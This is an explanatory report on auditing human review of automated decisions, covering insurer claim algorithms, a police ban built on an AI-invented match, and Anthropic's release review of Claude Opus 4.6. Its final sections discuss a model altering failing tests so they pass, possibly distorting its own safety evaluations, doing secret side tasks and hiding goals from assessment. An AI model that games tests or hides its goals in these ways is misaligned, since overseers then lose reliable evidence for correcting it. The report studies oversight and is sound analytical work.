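In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If they don't match, a company doctor signs the refusal. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing any patient records.

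One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even at four minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 8,000 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 340 hours in two months, enough to review about 4% of the claims at that pace.

Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would have meant hiring many more doctors. Refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about the price of many of the tests, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay. On this account, the system saved money because no doctor opened the file. An auditor would call that a fault in the design of the review rather than a backlog, and a few more doctors wouldn't fix it.

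Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. But a refusal can leave the patient with a bill, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal.

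Cigna's doctors had little time for some other decisions too. A later report by the same two news organisations describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, republished the report.

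naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set its staff a target based on an algorithm. Its nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with six million others in a database. Case managers assemble the records and recommend whether to keep paying, and a doctor makes the final decision. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents showing that naviHealth wanted each case manager's patients to stay within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

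One case manager usually had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves an hour for each patient's records, meetings and family conversations. But more time wouldn't have removed the conflict with the target. If a case manager concludes after careful review that one of those ten patients needs ten extra days, the other nine have to leave early by a total of nine days to meet the target. In effect, the target limits how often staff can disagree with the algorithm, and that limit is set before they have looked at any patient.

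UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth used the tool to refuse care or encouraged employees to do so. It said that medical directors base payment denials on Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures and didn't apply to the care of individual patients. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that their supervisors were intensely focused on the target. One said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including the target, and for filing documents late.

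No court has decided whether UnitedHealth let nH Predict replace doctors' judgment. Patients' families sued in November 2023, and the surviving parts of their lawsuit concern the insurer's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it developed and used the tool, how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The order doesn't require UnitedHealth to provide the source code.

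Some of these records go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare the insurer's practices before and after. An auditor would want much the same evidence. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which reported that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

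By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), and the judge had not yet considered whether the case could proceed as a class action. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that one suit over PxDx survived a partial ruling for Cigna. Under the schedule proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties to that suit would argue about class-action status until March 2027. The trial was then set for 30 November 2027.

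### When output grows faster than reviewers' hours

The car insurer can at least predict its workload, because making letters easier to write doesn't cause more accidents. Where anyone can submit AI-assisted work, V can grow much faster than C. Naito notes that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

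If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and reviewers' hours grow by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed the hours, however large the initial margin. If the hours don't grow, this takes ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is the initial ratio of available hours to needed hours and g is the annual growth rate of the load. A team that starts with twice the hours it needs, and whose load grows by 30% a year, runs out of time after about 2.6 years. Doubling the team adds another 2.6 years, and halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left.

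Naito therefore recommends limiting how much work enters review. For example, in 2026 the paper-sharing website arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Naito proposes scoring submissions by countable features, such as length and number of references, and capping the total load. In a simulation, this approach kept the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than hiring and training alone. But the simulation rests on assumed figures, and a cap delays people who have something worthwhile to submit.

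Software companies may have the largest gap between output and review time. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that contributions per engineer in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level. If that growth was steady, contributions per engineer doubled every four to five months, so doubling each engineer's review time would have kept up for only that long. An engineer who reviewed colleagues' code for half an hour a day in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to review 45 times as much in the same way.

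That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the amount of code is a poor measure of how much attention it needs. A change that renames something in 500 files is long but easy to check, and automated tests catch many mistakes without using a reviewer's time. Naito excludes work that a machine can verify, which includes some software. But tests check only the behaviour somebody thought to specify, and if the same model writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. The growth figures also don't show how much review Anthropic's code received.

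Another AI system could review the code. Naito objects that a person who approves work because an unverified AI checker passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. The objection is much weaker if the company has measured how many planted bugs the checker catches, including the kinds the code-writing model tends to make. Engineers could then focus on the changes that might do the most damage, such as those to payments or access controls.

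### What an auditor can measure

To calculate the coverage ratio, the auditor takes V from the system that sends the outputs, L from timed tests, and C from work schedules, minus time spent on other duties. The auditor then checks how reviewers are coping. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often they override the system or escalate a case. They also recommend setting a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions.

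An average review time can mislead. At the car insurer, an average of seven minutes could mean that handlers spent ten seconds on each of 900 letters and nearly half an hour on each of the other 300. The auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times, and separately at the times for letters where a mistake would do the most harm.

Auditors should consider the length of the queue together with the coverage ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, 600 letters would pile up every week if handlers spent 15 minutes on each. If there is no backlog, handlers must be skipping letters or spending less time on them. A growing queue would therefore be better evidence at this ratio that handlers were still reading properly, although a manager may regard an empty one as a success.

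The auditor should also compare ordinary days with the days before a deadline. The US Patent Office, for instance, checks examiners' quotas every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. If the insurer's handlers spend 12 minutes on a letter on Tuesday and three on the last afternoon of the month, the monthly average won't show the difference. Planting errors on both days would show whether the handlers miss more of them when rushed. The auditor can also ask who is able to postpone a deadline and whether anyone ever has. AI companies can face the same pressure when they test a new model shortly before its planned release.

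The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is easy to collect but can mislead. If the insurer's handlers correct 24 of 1,200 letters, the override rate is 2%. Even if every correction was justified, that rate could mean that the tool made 30 errors and handlers caught 80% of them, missing six, or that it made 120 errors and they caught 20%, missing 96.

Too little time can lower the override rate. In the worked example, handlers with enough time would correct 38 letters a week. If the insurer halved their time and their detection rate fell to 50%, they would correct 24, even though the tool was making as many mistakes as before.

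To tell these cases apart, the auditor can ask an independent expert to review a random sample of approved letters properly. As with the letters traced to a handler, if the expert finds no errors in 300 letters, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. If the expert finds three errors, this upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

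The limit also depends on how many errors the expert notices. If the expert notices only 80%, a clean sample of 300 shows that the true rate is below about 1.25%. Either way, the insurer sends 1,200 letters a week, so a dozen or more of them could still be wrong. Reviewing 300 letters at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, half of what the department has in a week. Spread over three months, the review takes about six hours a week, which even a busy team can manage.

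Complaints and appeals can't replace a random sample. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. But according to the same lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others with equally strong cases may be too ill. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate much more reliably by reviewing 300 refusals chosen at random.

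If the coverage ratio is well below one, the insurer could hire more handlers, use the tool for fewer kinds of claim, or shorten each review by showing the relevant evidence next to the draft. It could also send some low-risk letters without a full review, but a named manager should approve that decision, and the insurer should stop claiming that a handler checks every letter.

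## How do organisations discourage people from questioning a conclusion, and can an auditor tell?

Reviewers with enough time may still let a weak conclusion pass if they think objecting would achieve nothing or hurt their careers. An organisation's review culture is the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people question conclusions. West Midlands Police, the force responsible for Birmingham, had a weak review culture when it planned for a football match in November 2025. It gave officials several false claims about the visiting fans' history, and an AI system had invented at least one of them.

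### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, from Israel, on 6 November. The police expected protests and possible violence. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, a committee of police, council officials and others, advised Aston Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets. The advice caused an international outcry, and the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, ordered an inspection.

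*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives preliminary findings from about 200 documents, 20 interviews, and recordings and papers from six meetings. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, had a team that interviewed the chief constable, commanders at several levels, the chair of the advisory group, and the Dutch commanders who had policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

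That match had led to serious disorder, and it strongly influenced the planning for Birmingham. A West Midlands officer discussed it with the Dutch police by video on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after writing them up in an email, so Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

| October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | Police brief the advisory group orally, with one factual discrepancy |
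| 9 | The group's chair asks for a clearer reason to exclude the fans |
| 10 | A senior commander replies with a letter that contains false and exaggerated claims |
| 16 | Police brief the group again without repeating those claims, and the group advises excluding the fans |
| 24 | Police give the group a written report with more false claims, including an invented match |

The chair had asked for the written report after the public criticism, and intended to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham United, a London club, on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

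Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and doesn't attribute them to AI. For example, according to the report, 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. The report also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, by people who were apparently pro-Palestinian.

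All seven of these errors made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. If careless errors were independent and equally likely to make things look better or worse, the chance of all seven making them look worse would be 1 in 128. This is only a rough guide, because Cooke chose which errors to list and several concern the same events. But an auditor can easily check whether the errors in any report mostly favour one conclusion.

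Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. The inspectorate defines this as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke thought people inside the force should have challenged the recommendation more. He attributed the imbalance in the force's later communications to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

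### How much the AI error mattered

The invented match can't have caused the advice of 16 October, because it first reached the advisory group on 24 October. The IOPC, which investigates police misconduct, is therefore imprecise in saying that the briefing that day "underpinned" the ban. At most, the invented match could have helped to keep the ban in place.

AI may still have played an earlier part. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, cites confidential evidence that some of the claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. The MPs believe some information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. If so, commanders had AI output in mind when they made their recommendation. Cooke, writing a month earlier, had linked only the West Ham match to Copilot.

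The errors don't prove that the ban was wrong. The police had credible intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves", and both Cooke and the MPs accepted that the match was high-risk. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation. The MPs couldn't rule out political pressure, partly because local councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

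The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice gave the MPs a wrong explanation for the invented match. In December he blamed "social media scraping", and on 6 January he told them the force did not use AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he claimed an officer had "basically Googled" for earlier matches. He corrected his account in a letter six days later.

The MPs accepted that Guildford hadn't intended to mislead them. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people who knew about it hadn't told him at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had already asked him about AI in December. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He left on 16 January, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, according to The Droitwich Standard's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

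In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member could face findings of gross misconduct. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that Guildford's temporary successor, Scott Green, accepted the finding of confirmation bias and switched Copilot off across the force. The final inspection followed in September. It recommended quality checks on any intelligence that officers prepare with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommended that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI, and that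 a human always verify the output.

Declaring AI use would have drawn attention to the West Ham match, but perhaps to none of the other seven errors on Cooke's list. A rule requiring someone to check every important factual claim against its source would have covered all eight.

### How objections failed

Some people did raise doubts. On 9 October the advisory group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale", writing that members had challenged the proposal. The Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, warned the police that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. Elliott, a reporter for the radio station LBC, writes that a week after the ban, police chiefs heard they should have let the fans attend.

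The chair's request for a clearer rationale backfired. Such a request invites people to argue harder for what they already want, and the police replied with the inaccurate letter. The same thing happened after 16 October, when the group asked for written reasons for advice it had already given. The MPs concluded that this let the police "further harden their evidence", to the point of making false claims. The chair might have learned more by asking what evidence pointed the other way, or by asking the Dutch police to confirm the main facts in writing.

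The force had also limited its chances of hearing a different view. It apparently didn't consult police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently than in Amsterdam. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban, although the Trust's representative had explained that he didn't speak for local people.

An unusually large number of unusually senior police attended the advisory group's meetings, which added to the pressure on members. Cooke found that the force made its case so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept it. A council officer who doubted a claim about Amsterdam would have had to contradict several senior police officers about police intelligence.

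Aston Villa also asked the group to bring its meeting forward to 16 October, which contributed to the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives in time. In most organisations, people have to justify asking for another week but not skipping a check. An auditor can look for this pressure by comparing how long managers took over decisions that people questioned with how long they took over the rest. If the times are the same, the questions probably received little attention.

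### How people get used to a problem

Doubts can disappear gradually as well as in a rushed decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first seen damage to the rubber seals in such joints in 1981, but shuttles kept returning safely, so they came to accept more damage than the original design allowed.

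Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: people grow so used to departing from a standard that they stop noticing they are doing it. On her account, the engineers and managers followed the official procedures rather than breaking rules to save money. They analysed each problem and moved the limit of what they considered acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and the company's managers then withdrew the objection. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

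At the imaginary insurer, this could start with the 3% error limit that triggers re-approval of the drafting tool. In March the error rate is 3.4%, and managers attribute it to a hailstorm. In June they accept 4%, and by October nobody reacts to 5%. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before. The auditor should compare October's rate with the original 3% limit and list every exception since the approval. Managers may have good reasons to raise a limit, but they should do it openly and with new evidence.

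### The cost of admitting a mistake

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, expected better-run hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. In her 1996 study of eight hospital units, the better-led ones had higher recorded error rates. Her explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them.

Edmondson later used the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. In 1999 she reported that, among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors. This is a correlation within one company, so it can't show that making people feel safe causes them to speak up. The hospital study is more immediately useful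 to auditors, because it shows why few reported errors may be a bad sign.

An employee who makes a mistake with an unauthorised tool can't report it without admitting to breaking a rule. That may partly explain why news of the Copilot search took so long to reach the chief constable of West Midlands Police, though neither inquiry established this. Investigating the individuals may be justified, but other employees will see that a person whose AI search went wrong could lose their job. An organisation can reduce this problem by promising leniency to anyone who quickly reports an honest mistake and punishing only those who conceal one. The auditor would then check how managers treated the last few people who came forward.

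### The Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office refused for years to believe that its software could be wrong. Horizon, which it introduced in 1999, was accounting software from Fujitsu, not AI. It sometimes showed shortfalls in a branch's accounts when no money was missing. The Post Office made subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, repay these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of those cases.

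Subpostmasters objected, many of them repeatedly, but the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The Post Office also maintained that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu staff could.

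In 2012 the Post Office hired independent investigators, Second Sight, who criticised its Horizon system and its handling of complaints. The Post Office ended their work in 2015. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

The Post Office dealt with each dispute separately, so each subpostmaster seemed to be an isolated case of dishonesty or incompetence. An auditor who put the disputes together would have seen hundreds of unconnected people making similar complaints about the same software, Horizon. That would have been a strong reason to test the software, though not proof that it was faulty.

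Any organisation that acts on a computer's output should be able to show how someone can contest it. At the insurer, the auditor would check whether customers can see the evidence against them, whether someone other than the tool's owner decides the dispute, and how often customers win. If 300 customers dispute a letter in a year and none succeeds, it's more likely that the insurer never seriously considers that the tool might be wrong than that the tool is extraordinarily accurate.

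### What makes a challenge effective

In 2011 guidance on the models that banks use, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on the challengers' competence, incentives and influence. They need technical knowledge, separation from the people who built the model, and enough authority and support from senior managers for others to act on what they find. Auditors can also use this definition as a criterion outside banking.

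Birmingham's safety advisory group had formal influence, since it could have refused to recommend the ban, but the MPs concluded that such groups aren't equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. The police force's intelligence unit presumably had the competence to check the claims about Amsterdam, but some of those claims never reached the unit. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists planned changes to national guidance, including training for chairs, declarations of political interests and a process for referring difficult cases to someone more senior. That process would give chairs more influence over the police, but somebody would still have to check the facts.

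The auditor can test how much influence objectors have by looking at what happened to past objections. Suppose the insurer's compliance officer has objected to 15 changes to the drafting tool in two years and managers have altered none of them. The officer may be competent and motivated but evidently has little influence. If managers had altered all 15, that would be more encouraging, but the auditor should find out whether the officer had learned to raise only objections they would accept.

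A veto gives a challenger the most influence. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites crewed spaceflight as a field where organisations restructured management to give more junior decision-makers stronger veto powers. However, a veto also lets one mistaken person stop useful work. A formal veto may also be unusable in practice, so the auditor should ask who last used it and how that person's career has gone since. A later section covers who can object to a model's release at an AI company.

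### Gathering evidence about culture

Other industries already audit culture. Manheim and colleagues note that safety culture audits are common in aviation, where the US regulator assesses how employees perceive safety culture and how important they consider safety to their own work. The nuclear industry also stresses that regulators should oversee safety culture as well as individual safeguards. An auditor can use several sources of evidence, but each can mislead.

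| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews across ranks | Different accounts of the same event | Managers may choose or coach the interviewees |
| Anonymous surveys | How common a fear is, and where | The most frightened people may not answer |
| Meetings | Who speaks, and what happens after a doubt | People behave differently in front of an auditor |
| Records of dissent | Whether objections changed anything | People may raise doubts only in conversation |
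| Speak-up channels | How managers treat reports and the people who make them | Few reports may mean few problems or little trust |
| Logs and finished work | Whether people follow the stated policy | They don't show why people behave as they do |

The auditor should choose interviewees from the full staff list and ask about particular events rather than general feelings. People are likely to say yes out of politeness when asked "Do you feel free to disagree with the tool?" If the auditor instead asks "When did you last reject a draft, and what happened?", the answer can be checked against the logs. The auditor should also interview more than one person. In the West Midlands inspection, the chief constable told the inspectors that the force hadn't used AI for the report, and another interviewee contradicted him.

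In a survey, the gap between managers' and staff's answers may be more informative than the average. If 92% of the insurer's managers and 58% of its handlers agree that a handler can reject drafts without getting into trouble, the managers probably overestimate how safe it is for handlers to do so. The auditor should publish results only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified, since members of a team of four will doubt that their answers are anonymous.

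The response rate matters as well. Suppose half the handlers reply, and 20% of those are afraid to object. The true figure for all handlers could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the others are afraid, to 60%, if they all are.

When observing a meeting, the auditor notes whether the most senior person gives an opinion first, whether anyone disagrees afterwards, and whether the minutes record the disagreement. Recordings of past meetings are better evidence, because the participants weren't performing for an auditor. Cooke used recordings to establish that the police briefings to the advisory group had been more accurate and balanced than the letter and the written report.

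Records of dissent include emails, minutes, comments on drafts and entries in issue-tracking software. For each objection, the auditor checks who received it, whether they answered it, and whether anything changed. An organisation can reject an objection, but it should be able to explain why.

An absence of objections is hard to interpret, so the auditor can compare private doubts with recorded ones. At the insurer, the auditor could ask handlers to say anonymously, soon after approving a letter, whether they had serious doubts about it. If they report doubts about 30 of 200 letters but raised only 4 of these with anyone, they kept quiet about the other 26. The auditor then needs to find out why. The handlers may be afraid, or they may have found that their manager never replies.

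To audit a speak-up channel, the auditor counts the reports, measures how long responses took, and checks what happened to the people who spoke up. Comparing their pay rises and promotions with those of similar colleagues could reveal retaliation, although a small organisation may have too few cases to show a pattern. The channel's records must stay confidential during the audit, or the auditor could expose the people the channel is meant to protect.

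The auditor also compares stated policy with practice, as with the insurer's two-second approvals. Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", where a company appears to care about safety without becoming any safer. Organisations can likewise carry out reforms without showing real change. *November 2026*, a newsletter from the police-powers campaign group StopWatch UK (2026), quotes a new review of London's Metropolitan Police that makes this distinction.

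### What routine audit found at West Midlands Police

The force had internal auditors throughout the affair. Their *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) gives "reasonable assurance" that governance and controls were good and generally working in the year to March 2026. The auditors had finished 27 audits, none of them about the Maccabi match. Lynn Joyce, who heads the team, took the published findings of the inspectorate and the MPs into account before reaching this conclusion.

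Joyce reported effective leadership, clear reporting lines and good attendance at the force's senior boards. Cooke had found that the force did not give the match the strategic oversight it needed, including at the most senior levels. Both could be right, because attendance at regular board meetings is poor evidence of how senior officers behave when a decision is urgent and politically sensitive.

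The internal auditors did find one of the underlying problems, poor record-keeping, which they identified as a common cause of weaknesses across the force. They gave their lowest rating to an audit of information governance. The officer who threw away the notes of the Dutch call was following a habit that the auditors had seen elsewhere. But an annual conclusion about a whole police force averages out such findings, so a reader could easily take it as reassurance about decisions that nobody had audited. Auditing a few important decisions, chosen at random, from the first evidence to the final recommendation would have had a better chance of catching a problem like this.

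### The review of Boeing's safety culture

One of the most thorough public examples is the expert review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress ordered after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, and reported in February 2024.

The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had several channels for reporting concerns, but employees were confused about which to use and when. Some doubted that the company would protect them from retaliation.

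The panel looked closely at the Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. They work for the company whose designs they may have to reject, so they are in a similar position to internal reviewers of an AI system. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel considered this an improvement but found that it still left room for retaliation through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed.

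This finding is especially useful because anyone with access to the company's rules can check whether an annoyed manager can influence an engineer's salary. Whether the engineer feels afraid, by contrast, is partly a matter of opinion. The panel couldn't measure how much the disconnect increased the risk of an accident, and a review on this scale would be far too expensive for most companies.

### Can anyone measure culture?

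A sceptic would object that culture is too vague to audit. It has no agreed unit of measurement, two auditors could interpret the same silent meeting differently, and staff who know an auditor is coming can rehearse their answers. Managers could also improve a survey score by telling employees that the department would lose its budget if the result were bad.

This is a serious objection to relying on any single source, and to any audit that reduces culture to a score. It is weaker when the auditor compares several sources that fail in different ways. Staff can rehearse for an interview, for example, but they can't rewrite last year's emails without leaving traces. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, compared sources on a large scale for an earlier report, *Activism and impartiality*. It reviewed over 4,000 documents, heard from more than 400 people, received over 4,000 survey responses and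 analysed 857,000 police social media posts.

Interviews, a survey and emails are stronger evidence of fear when they agree than any one of them is alone. Suppose that each source wrongly suggests fear in 30% of departments where staff speak freely, and correctly suggests it in 70% of departments where they are afraid to. If the auditor initially puts the probability of a fearful department at 50%, one such result raises it to 70%. Three that agree raise it to about 93%, provided that they are independent. If the same manager chose the interviewees, distributed the survey and selected the emails, the three results may be worth little more than one.

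The auditor can also make the conclusion narrower. "The department has a poor culture" is hard to prove and easy for managers to dismiss. Managers can check a more specific finding, such as "Handlers had serious doubts about 30 of the 200 letters we sampled and raised their doubts about 4 of them." They can start by asking what happened after handlers raised those four doubts.

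## How do AI companies decide that a model is safe to release, and who challenges the decision?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described its decision in unusual detail. METR, an outside evaluator, then examined part of the reasoning and published its criticisms. These documents show who tested the model, who questioned the results and who decided to release it. Anthropic followed a careful procedure, but on one important question it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

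### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force when Opus 4.6 was assessed, the company tested what a new model could do and chose safeguards to match. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, three specialist teams evaluated the model and summarised their findings in a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team, a separate internal group, reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, made the decision after receiving both the report and the criticism.

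The testers examined several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any version achieved. This was cautious because a model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is.

The two decision-makers concluded that Opus 4.6 needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3, which include filters against misuse and security against theft. They also concluded that it had reached neither the next threshold for help with weapons nor the AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.

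The Alignment Stress Testing team has the expertise for an effective challenge and some distance from the people who ran the tests. Its influence is harder to judge because it advises the people who decide. An auditor would compare its written objections with the final report and ask whether any had ever delayed a release.

### A survey of 16 employees

Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out capabilities than for confirming them. A model that can't finish a four-hour programming task presumably can't do a researcher's job. Finishing the task is much weaker evidence that it can, because a researcher also has to manage vague projects for weeks and decide which problems matter.

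Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic associates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic accepted that these tests no longer provided useful evidence that the model was below the AI R&D-4 capability level, and relied mainly on asking its technical staff.

The 16 survey respondents judged whether better tools and supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their judgment, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each had either used a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore also gives the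 result as 0 of 16.

Inconsistent answers deserve a second look, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 people who had said no. Rechecking only the yes answers can lower their number but can't raise it. If one of the 11 had said no because they misread the question, nobody would have found out. Questioning all 16 again would have been fairer, preferably with an interviewer who didn't know their original answers.

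Anthropic also hadn't decided beforehand how many yes answers would matter. It expected a model at the threshold to get "many" across most areas of the company's work, so it is unclear whether 5 of 16 would have been enough.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that the claim of 0 of 16 from the staff survey somewhat overstates the results, and warns that the follow-up may have pressured people to change their answers. METR classed this as a minor issue. It objected more strongly to relying on a small staff survey at all. It didn't expect such a survey to catch dangerous new capabilities reliably, and thought it was still feasible to build tests that would set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic later revised its risk report in response to METR, which then dropped some of its criticisms, but not the one about the survey.

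Anthropic used a survey because it thought the model's effect on real work might be a more accurate measure than a fixed set of tasks. It deliberately included people who weren't heavy users of the model, and it wants to ask a wider range of staff in future. It acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

A different answer wouldn't have stopped the release. The AI R&D-4 threshold required AI Safety Level 3 security, which was already in place, and a written explanation of how Anthropic had addressed the risks of a model pursuing its own harmful goals. Anthropic wrote such a report anyway because it was uncertain about the threshold. That is a sensible way to handle a measurement people don't trust, but the company published the report a few days after the launch.

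### Using the model to debug its own tests

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, to analyse the results and to fix problems "under time pressure". A model with hidden goals could in principle use such work to distort the evidence about itself. Anthropic warned that, as models improve and schedules stay short, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

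Anthropic thought the risk was small this time. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring if the model helped maintain the tests that looked for those goals. The argument from training methods doesn't have this problem, but METR only "mostly" agreed with it. METR was uncertain about the further claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment.

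An honest mistake seems more likely than sabotage. A model asked to fix a failing test may change the test so that it passes, and an engineer with a deadline may approve the change. Anthropic's tests had faults, including grading failures, which it found by having Claude compare results across models. It judged that they didn't change the overall picture. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. Although this mistake made the model look more dangerous, it left METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere.

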